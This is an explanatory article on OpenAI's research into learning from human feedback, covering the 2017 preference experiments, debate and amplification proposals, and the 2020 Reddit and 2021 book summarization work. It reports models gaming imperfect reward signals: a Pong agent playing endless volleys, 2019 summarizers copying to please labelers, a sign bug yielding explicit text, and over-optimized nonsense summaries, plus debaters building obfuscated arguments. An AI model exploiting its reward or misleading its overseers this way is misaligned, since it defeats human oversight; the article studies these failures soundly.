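# Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback: OpenAI's Oversight Research and the Making of ChatGPT

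## Background: supervising AI output that people cannot easily check

In 2020 a team at OpenAI trained language models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. The team had people pick the better of two summaries of the same post, fitted a second model to those judgments, and trained the summarizing models to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A year later much the same team extended it to summarizing whole novels. OpenAI later used RLHF for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions, and for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022.

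The researchers worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and better summaries were only part of their purpose. They expected AI systems to produce work too long or too technical for a person to check, and they wanted a way to keep human judgment in the training of such systems. People in the field still disagree about whether the research served that purpose and whether it hastened the arrival of commercial chatbots.

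### What a language model learns from text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, 175 billion of them in the largest GPT-3, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of writing. To produce text, the model chooses a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats. This procedure is not designed to produce useful answers. Given a Reddit post, a pretrained model might continue with a reply or another post, since those often follow posts on the web. One way to get a summary is to put examples of good summaries before the post, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did with the untuned models it used for comparison.

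Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Developers collect outputs of the kind they want, usually written by people, and train the model to give those outputs a high probability. Reddit is a free source of example summaries, because many posters end with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a line or two that condenses the post. After fine-tuning on these, a model can summarize without a specially worded prompt.

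A model trained on human-written summaries has still only learned to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues traced the gap between imitation and quality to several causes, the plainest being that the training objective doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. Suppose a poster's own summary reads "my boss refused". Training rewards the model for giving high probability to those exact words. It penalizes probability placed on "manager" as well as on "agreed", although "manager" is a harmless synonym and "agreed" reverses the story. The objective also pushes the model to reproduce every example in the data, including careless summaries. And because the model trained on human sentences but has to continue its own when it writes, it can encounter text unlike its training data, and the quality of its writing can degrade. Making the model larger does not reliably fix these problems.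 In the later InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues observed that larger language models are not inherently better at following a user's intent.

### Training on judgments

RLHF starts from the supervised model and adds a loop. The researchers sample several outputs for the same input, and labelers (people paid to write example outputs or to compare model outputs) pick the better one from each pair. The researchers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones people will prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that score well. The researchers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, update the reward model and repeat.

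The researchers use a reward model in place of human judgment because people are slow and expensive. OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labelers in the 2020 project made about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, whereas the policy trained on a million summaries. A policy that trains hard enough against the reward model may find outputs that score well but that people dislike, so the researchers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the supervised model it started from.

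### When the judge cannot judge

The loop assumes that a labeler can tell which of two outputs is better. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) gives the example of training a model to summarize an entire sub-field of scientific research. A person would need a huge amount of time and expertise to write an example summary or judge which of two is better. A developer could use easier measures instead, such as how often the words relate to the topic or whether individual sentences are accurate. But a summary could do well on both and still leave out the main dispute in the field, and training will push the model toward faults that these measures don't detect.

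The term for this problem, scalable oversight, comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four co-authors. Their example was an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so the robot has to learn from quick signals such as whether any dirt is visible. If it learns only from visible dirt, it may sweep the mess under the rug. *Concrete Problems* framed the task as making the best use of a limited number of careful evaluations. It suggested first showing a learning system its true reward on perhaps a tenth of its attempts, then moving on to Atari games, and eventually letting humans provide the rewards.

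In that version, the human is a competent judge who lacks time. Later authors stress that people may also lack the competence to judge. Bowman, Askell and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, in which case extra time may not help. Here, scalable oversight covers both problems and means giving a model a reliable training signal on tasks that people find too long or too difficult to evaluate unaided. OpenAI's first experiment with human comparisons eased the shortage of time but not the shortage of competence.

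### The 2017 experiment

In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who led the experiment, explained why he began with the simple version of the idea. Since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was to have humans, perhaps with AI help, evaluate what a model does, and to train the model to do what they rate highly. He expected problems with this approach, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to respond. But before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical "for more boring reasons", so they weren't interested in the deeper flaws. The more elaborate remedies he had in mind also depended on learning from expensive feedback. He built the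 basic method to make work on its flaws possible and to give people a reason to do it.

Christiano was defending his record against critics who thought the research had done more harm than good, but his account fits what he and his colleagues published at the time. The 2016 paper had already treated the scarcity of human evaluation as the obstacle. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, listed economical use of human feedback among their requirements and ended by calculating what the feedback cost. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, also gave safety as a motive, because people who write a goal by hand tend to get it slightly wrong, and a system that pursues that goal can behave dangerously.

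The experiment, a collaboration between OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. A reinforcement learning system ordinarily receives a score after each action, but the researchers hid the score. Instead, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They said which clip showed better behavior, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The agent kept practising while people compared clips of its practice and a reward model was updated with their answers. The researchers asked for comparisons because they had found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

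The contractors answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. This took between half an hour and five hours and covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues found that on the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with full access to the score. The Atari results were more mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the score, because labelers rewarded any progress toward overtaking, whereas the game awards points only for a completed pass. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, and on two of the robot tasks one of the paper's authors gave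 the feedback instead of the contractors, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The more striking result came from a task that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from about 900 comparisons, which the authors made in under an hour. People can easily recognize a good backflip, even though a formula that rewards one is hard to write. Computing for an Atari game cost about $25, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. This largely removed the objection that human feedback was too expensive, at least for tasks like these.

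When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then froze the reward model, the agent exploited the model's gaps, a failure that recurs throughout the later work. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical volleys. Fresh comparisons during training corrected this because people could see the odd behavior and mark it down. That remedy works only if people notice the problem, which anybody can do from a two-second clip of Pong but not from a similarly brief look at a summary of a research field.

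### Three proposals for harder tasks

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three ideas for extending human judgment to work that a person cannot evaluate alone. The summarization team later drew on all three.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person faced with a question that is too hard breaks it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to produce that answer directly. This lets it handle harder subquestions, so the person and the model's copies can answer harder questions in the next round. At the start, the model answers at random and learns only what the person could have said unaided. The person never needs to see the whole problem. To find the largest risks in a hundred-page design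 document, for example, they could ask questions about small parts of it. In a test on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program played the human, and Christiano and his colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can split up messy real-world tasks.

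Debate uses rival AI agents instead of helpful copies. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei described a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and one wins only if the other loses. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not every consideration about every destination. The method depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which it calls an empirical matter. In the paper's test on images of handwritten digits, the judge, an image classifier, identified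 59.4% of digits correctly from six pixels and 88.9% when two debating agents chose which six to reveal. Debate has proved harder with language. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that by 2020 Barnes and Christiano had identified the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build a case so long and tangled that the honest one has no short reply. More encouragingly, the 2024 paper found that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate on questions about stories it could not read.

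Recursive reward modeling stays closest to RLHF. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that a person train an agent by evaluating its outputs, then use that agent to help evaluate the next, more capable one. Their main example was an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training signal would take far too long, so helper agents would summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop to help the person judge the book. These jobs are simpler than writing a novel, and ordinary reward modeling can train agents to do them. As the chain grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluating and trusts machines with the rest. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next, and warned that if the helpers neglect some aspect of the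 work, the new agent may optimize that aspect in an undesirable direction.

Leike and colleagues stated outright an assumption on which their scheme rests, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Computer science has a well-studied version of this. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed route is quick. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP, and they resemble tasks where a person can judge an answer without help. Irving and colleagues argued that debate reaches further. Write H(q, x, y) for the verdict of a judge H on question q after Alice has said x and Bob has replied y, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. In a two-step debate Alice wins under perfect play if

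∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has some statement x that survives every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". They proved that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question (no faster than some fixed power of it), a judge limited to a polynomial number of steps can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger. The proof assumes debaters who play perfectly and a judge who follows an algorithm, and the authors offered it as an analogy for human judges.

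### Why language, and why summaries

None of these schemes could get far until RLHF worked on language tasks, because people delegate subquestions and follow debates in words. Irving and colleagues eventually wanted debates in natural language and used images only because the dialogue models of the time were too weak. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which reported OpenAI's first full experiment with RLHF on language models, added that people often express complex information about their values in natural language, which they have no occasion to do when training a simulated robot. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, said the motive was to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

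The move took longer than planned. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano meant to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by about the end of that year, but both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. A prototype built in mid-2017 on an older type of neural network did not look promising enough to scale up. By his account, amplification was planned from the start, which supports his claim that RLHF was a first step toward something else, though this is his own recollection.

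Stiennon and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing summarization as the next step. It has a long history in language research, so there were established methods to compare against. Summary quality is also subjective, and they doubted anyone could measure it without human judgment. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, compares a summary with a human-written one, and other researchers had criticized it for tracking human opinion poorly. A summarizer that makes things up also does little harm and is fairly easy to catch, though Stiennon and colleagues were motivated partly by the expectation that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

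The OpenAI researchers chose Reddit posts over the news articles that most summarization researchers used because news is too easy to summarize by copying. Journalists put the main points first, and the team's labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary that came with it. A model could have done well on news without learning to condense. Reddit posts ramble, and copying did badly on them. They are also short enough for a labeler to read in full before comparing two summaries, so the researchers could check the labelers' choices against their own, which would have been difficult with a novel.

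## The 2020 experiment: summarizing Reddit posts from human comparisons

The researchers had reason to want that check, because in their 2019 experiment the labelers had rewarded something other than good summaries and the team had not caught it during training.

### The copying problem

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In two of their four tasks, the model had to continue a passage of fiction, in a cheerful style for one and a vividly descriptive style for the other. Labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

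The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels for each. The scores looked even better. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to each dataset's human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The researchers called this worrisome, because a language model of that size was very unlikely to write better than people almost every time. They found that the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. They called it a "smart copier" because it skipped greetings and other preamble. A baseline that took the first three sentences still beat it slightly on both datasets.

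A sentence copied from a post is usually true of the post. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 were accurate from the model that copied, against 8 from a model with supervised fine-tuning, which paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. That explains why labelers preferred copying to bad paraphrase, but not why they preferred it to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, because that is quick and easy to do. The labelers' choices trained the reward model to favor copying, and the reward model in turn trained the policy to copy.

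A later check on a sample of questions found that labelers agreed with the researchers less often than the researchers agreed with each other. On Reddit summaries, two authors picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while an author and a labeler did so 38% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%.

The way the team collected labels made this hard to catch. While the policy trained, new comparisons arrived continuously and the software retrained the reward model 19 times. The 2017 Pong result was a good argument for this approach, but by the time anyone identified a careless labeler, that person's choices might already have shaped the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they should collect comparisons in batches next time.

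### Getting labelers and researchers to agree

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare summaries in large batches. After each batch, the team trained a new reward model on every comparison collected so far, then used the resulting policies to write summaries for later batches. Because they did not collect labels during training runs, the researchers had time to inspect them.

The researchers also worked much more closely with the labelers. According to OpenAI's blog post on the project, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. The researchers made many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early labelers before writing instructions for the rest. New labelers went through paid training, where they learned which summary the researchers had picked in some comparisons and why. The team kept those who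 were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers could then ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours. Between 10% and 20% of each person's tasks came from a common pool, so the team could compare labelers with one another.

Someone who has just read a post will understand even a vague summary of it, so labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. Then they read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. They judged each summary by how faithfully it would convey the post to somebody who could read only the summary.

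On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Guessing would give 50%. A labeler's choice therefore predicted a researcher's about as well as another researcher's choice did. The two ranges overlap, so the higher figure for labelers is not evidence that they understood the task better than the researchers. The percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2019, when people chose among four summaries, but the wide gap between labelers and researchers had disappeared. The 77% comes from comparisons of summaries by one small supervised model. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, falling to about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs.

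Many of the remaining disagreements were about taste. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both problems but claimed she was having doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other accurately said she feared crying and offending her mother-in-law, but left out everything else. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. Researchers who had discussed comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from weighing accuracy against coverage differently.

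High agreement meant that the labelers had adopted the researchers' idea of a good summary. That matters little for posts about fleas and wedding dresses. But Stiennon and colleagues warned that for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' own labels are probably the wrong standard, and that developers should hire labelers from the groups the model will affect.

### From comparisons to a reward model

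The experiment used a public collection of about three million Reddit posts with their authors' TL;DRs. The researchers removed duplicates, posts on unsuitable topics and posts too long for the models, and kept only those with TL;DRs of 24 to 48 tokens, roughly one or two sentences. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them about relationships. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on these TL;DRs, and each later stage started from the fine-tuned models.

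For each comparison, a labeler saw one post and two summaries, which could come from the supervised models, from policies already trained with human feedback, or from the original poster. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which models to sample from, and thought a simpler scheme would probably reproduce their results.

The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, in place of a prediction of the next token. Training adjusts it to minimize

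loss(r_θ) = −E_{(x, y₀, y₁, i) ∼ D} [ log σ( r_θ(x, yᵢ) − r_θ(x, y₁₋ᵢ) ) ].

Here x is a post and y₀ and y₁ are the two summaries of it. The index i is 0 or 1 and marks the summary that the labeler preferred, so yᵢ is the winner and y₁₋ᵢ the loser. D is the set of comparisons, and E means the average over it. The score that the reward model gives to summary y of post x is r_θ(x, y), and θ stands for the model's parameters. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. (The version that Stiennon and colleagues published in the NeurIPS conference proceedings omits the minus sign, without which training would have to maximize the expression.)

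Suppose the reward model gives the winner a score of 1.2 and the loser 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model gave the labeler's choice a 73% probability. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the probability would have been about 27% and the loss about 1.31. Training changes θ to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of winners relative to losers, most strongly where the model gave the labeler's choice a low probability.

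The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer a summary scoring 1.0 to an average reference summary about 73% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues tested what the reward model had learned. When they swapped who did what in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. They also had labelers improve summaries with small edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this sensitivity to small but important changes.

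The tests also exposed flaws in the reward models. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edit 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, so the model favored length more than people did. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, perhaps because many posts in its training data end by asking for advice. The larger model usually avoided this mistake.

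### Training the policy

With the reward model fixed, the researchers trained the policy on a larger set of 287,790 posts. They could use posts whose TL;DRs they had rejected, since this stage needs no human-written summary. The policy writes a summary and receives the reward

R(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) − β log [ π^RL_φ(y|x) / π^SFT(y|x) ].

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π^RL_φ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with parameters φ, writes summary y for post x, and π^SFT(y|x) is the probability that the original supervised model writes the same summary. RL stands for reinforcement learning and SFT for supervised fine-tuning. The number β sets the strength of the deduction, and the main experiments used 0.05. The second term is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure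 of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose the policy has become 1,000 times as likely as the supervised model to write the summary that scored 1.2. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty is 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35, and the policy receives about 0.85. A summary that both models are equally likely to write receives no penalty. The final policies had a divergence of 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, so their average penalties were 0.9 and 0.7 points.

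The KL penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text for which the reward model was trained on human judgments. It also discourages the policy from using one stock phrasing for every post. A programming error in 2019 had shown the penalty's effect on fluency. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural English while optimizing for low ratings. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep at the time and discovered the problem when training had finished.

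The reward model scores only finished summaries, so the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to estimate how each of a summary's thirty or forty tokens affected the score. It uses an additional network, called the value function, to predict the finished summary's reward from a partly written one. If the prediction rises after the policy writes a token, PPO makes that token more likely in that context, and if it falls, less likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. Earlier work had used one network as both policy and value function. Stiennon and colleagues used two, which kept early updates to the value function from damaging the policy's ability to write, and found that this led to higher reward.

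### How people rated the summaries

To measure quality, the team had labelers compare each model's summary with the reference summary for posts the models had not been trained on. Labelers preferred the summary from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summary about 70% of the time.

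Some of this gain came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the longest length allowed. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate what labelers would choose if the lengths were equal. With this adjustment, the larger policy's win rate against reference summaries fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The adjustment assumes that length affects preferences in the same simple way for every system.

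Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the important information, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies trained with human feedback beat the supervised models on all four, with the biggest improvement in coverage. The larger policy scored 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The references were TL;DRs that Reddit users had written quickly and without pay, and OpenAI cautioned in its post that the models had probably not reached human-level performance, because people could write better summaries than these. The models also still made inaccurate statements.

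The 2020 models did not copy the way the 2019 models had. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of each summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. It was 46.0% for the larger policy and 48.9% for the supervised model it started from. Better labels may not be the only reason for the change, because the team also used larger models, separate policy and value networks, and a supervised starting model that already paraphrased. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from a supervised model in 2019, and that version copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time. But it was often inaccurate, and in 80% of comparisons labelers preferred the model that copied. The 2020 results show that the changes worked in combination, but not how much each contributed.

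The researchers then ran the Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. Labelers gave the following average ratings for overall quality:

| Summary of a news article | Average length (characters) | Rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B policy, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
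| Reference summary | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, Google's 11B model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the Reddit-trained policy was rated nearly as high as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. According to OpenAI's post, it would have been rated higher than the reference summaries at equal length. This is good evidence that the policy learned something about summarizing in general, rather than the habits of Reddit posters. But copying an article's first three sentences scored highest, and the references were poor. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the first three sentences to the reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

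The same experiments gave a strong reason to distrust ROUGE, an automatic measure of a summary's overlap with a reference summary. When labelers compared two summaries by the supervised models, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs written by the policy trained with human feedback, ROUGE matched the labelers' choices no better than chance, while the reward model still matched them 62% of the time. On Reddit posts, the policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, although people clearly preferred the policies' summaries.

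### Over-optimization

A reward model trained on about 65,000 comparisons is bound to score some summaries wrongly, especially ones unlike those in its training data. To find out how much this matters, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. A weaker penalty allows more optimization for a high score. They had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

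At first, more optimization against the reward model produced better summaries. Beyond a certain point, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's approval fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries, a problem called over-optimization. OpenAI's blog post gives the example of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old snowboarder who asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. An ordinary model produced an acceptable summary, which said that a "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time". The over-optimized model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a profane demand to change a "policy" that the Reddit post never mentions. The same model ended its summaries of other posts in nearly the same way.

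The cause is a selection effect. The reward model scores some ordinary summaries too high and others too low, but training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well, including summaries the reward model overrates. The further the policy moves from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, the larger these errors can be, and the more of the policy's apparent progress comes from them. According to OpenAI's post, the best summaries had predicted scores about equal to those of the top 1% of reference summaries. The reward model had been trained on few examples with higher scores.

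When the researchers optimized for ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices by only about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

Fresh comparisons also help, as they had in Pong. The team trained its final reward model on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies that had optimized hard against its predecessor, so the training data included people's judgments of the kinds of text such policies write. However, the researchers could find the point where quality began to fall only by asking people, because the reward model's own scores kept going up. Labelers could see at a glance that the gymnastics summary was nonsense, but the same test would miss over-optimization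 that made a policy's summaries look better to them.

### Which part of the method did the work?

The models behind the 61% and 43% results differed in both the kind of data they learned from and the labor that went into it. The first learned from comparisons that took trained, paid labelers thousands of hours to make, and the second learned from TL;DRs that Reddit users had written for free. A fair test would have spent the same labeler time on writing excellent summaries and fine-tuned a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they had not done this because it was too expensive. They argued that comparisons should work better than examples on tasks where writing a good example takes a lot of skill or time. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. The team first compared the two kinds of data the following year, in its work on books.

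Soon after the paper appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection, arguing that the method combines two largely unrelated ideas. One is to improve a model using people's preferences between outputs, and the other is to use reinforcement learning to raise a score given to a whole passage of text. The score could come from any source, since PPO treats the reward model as a black box, and preferences can be used in other ways. The good results might come mostly from the reward model, with reinforcement learning adding little despite being resource-intensive and unstable, and the paper didn't separate their effects.

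Nostalgebraist thought it might be possible to do without the second idea. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, the mistake is in one word. A person could mark that word as bad, and training could make it less likely in that context. Under RLHF, the person can only reject the whole passage. One model then has to learn what the person disliked, and another has to rediscover which word caused it. Marking words seems right for factual slips, but it works less well for poor coverage, the fault that human feedback did most to correct. When a summary leaves out the main point of a post, there is no bad word to mark. People can judge the omission only by looking at the whole summary, and the training method must then turn that judgment into changes in individual words.

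Stiennon and colleagues had one piece of evidence on how much reinforcement learning contributed. They compared PPO with best-of-N, a method that involves no further training of the policy. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, up to 2,048 in their tests, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Labelers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality when the two had the same average reward, though the researchers did not publish the figures. This supports nostalgebraist's suspicion that the reward model accounted for much of the benefit. Reinforcement learning makes the model more efficient to use, because the trained policy writes a good summary in one attempt, while best-of-N may need hundreds.

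Later researchers replicated the result and looked for simpler substitutes for PPO. The Reddit task became a standard test for them. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) proposes one such substitute and still uses the task, with PPO as the baseline.

Nostalgebraist also pointed out that the people who judged the final summaries apparently came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained the reward model. A model trained on certain people's preferences should please those people more than a model that wasn't. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of evaluation "perilous", and the smart copiers of 2019, which the labelers had loved, showed the danger. The 2020 researchers had a better defense, because they had checked the labelers' verdicts on the final summaries and agreed with 73% of them. But the labelers had learned their standard from the researchers. The experiment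 therefore shows convincingly that RLHF can train a model to meet a standard that a group of people share and can apply. It is weaker evidence that an outside reader would find the summaries more useful.

The first of these results matters more for the question of oversight. Before 2020 the team had not shown that human comparisons could make a language model better at a task like this by the researchers' own standards, and in 2019 the method had successfully optimized for the wrong thing.

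### Work that labelers could check

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one GPU running for most of a year. OpenAI's post nevertheless argued that human feedback could save developers money. A small model trained with feedback could outperform a much larger one trained without it, so getting high quality on a particular task would cost less with feedback than with scale. Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that the method could work for any task in which people can compare outputs, and gave dialogue as their first example. Both points bear on the later history of chatbots, although the paper contains no experiments with dialogue or following instructions.

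The experiment was a deliberately easy test of scalable oversight. The posts were at most 512 tokens long, a few hundred words, so a labeler could check a summary against the whole post. Every safeguard in the project depended on labelers being able to do this. For instance, the researchers could find the point of over-optimization because people could easily recognize the bad summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues listed tasks where people can't easily evaluate a model's output as a future direction, and noted that in such cases it is especially hard to tell whether a system is doing what its designers intended. OpenAI's post gave the example of questions whose answers would take a person a lot of research to verify. The researchers proposed training models to help people evaluate, citing the 2018 paper on iterated amplification. These models could also learn from human feedback, provided that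 people could judge whether they were helping.

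## The 2021 experiment: summarizing whole books

In September 2021, Wu and colleagues published the results of training versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, most of them novels. Books were a natural next task for a team that wanted models to help people judge other models' work, because a person has to read a book to check a summary of it properly. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, and labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read one. The models could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so they could not process a book in a single pass.

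The team chose fiction because they thought it was the hardest kind of book to summarize. Most sentences in a novel describe a small event, so a summarizer can't produce a good summary just by picking out the important sentences, as it can with a news story.

Their solution was task decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to do or judge and then combining the answers. In the general version, a model also learns how to do the splitting. Given the task of writing a research report on climate change, it might first create a subtask of listing the most promising measures, and then, as part of that, a subtask of estimating how effective it would be to reduce food waste. For summarization, a simple program can divide the text, so the model has to learn only how to summarize. The project was therefore a simplified form of iterated amplification, in which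 the program did all the splitting.

### From 200 passages to one summary

The program cuts a book of average length into roughly 200 passages of about 600 tokens each, preferably at chapter breaks or blank lines. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group. This produces about 20 summaries, which the program joins in groups of up to eight for another round. In the last round, the model combines the few that remain into a summary of the book. The summaries form a tree, usually with four levels, and the model works directly from the book's text only at the lowest level.

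Each round is meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet*, one of the examples in OpenAI's online demonstration. The model reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to seven summaries totaling 692 words, and finally to one summary of 116 words.

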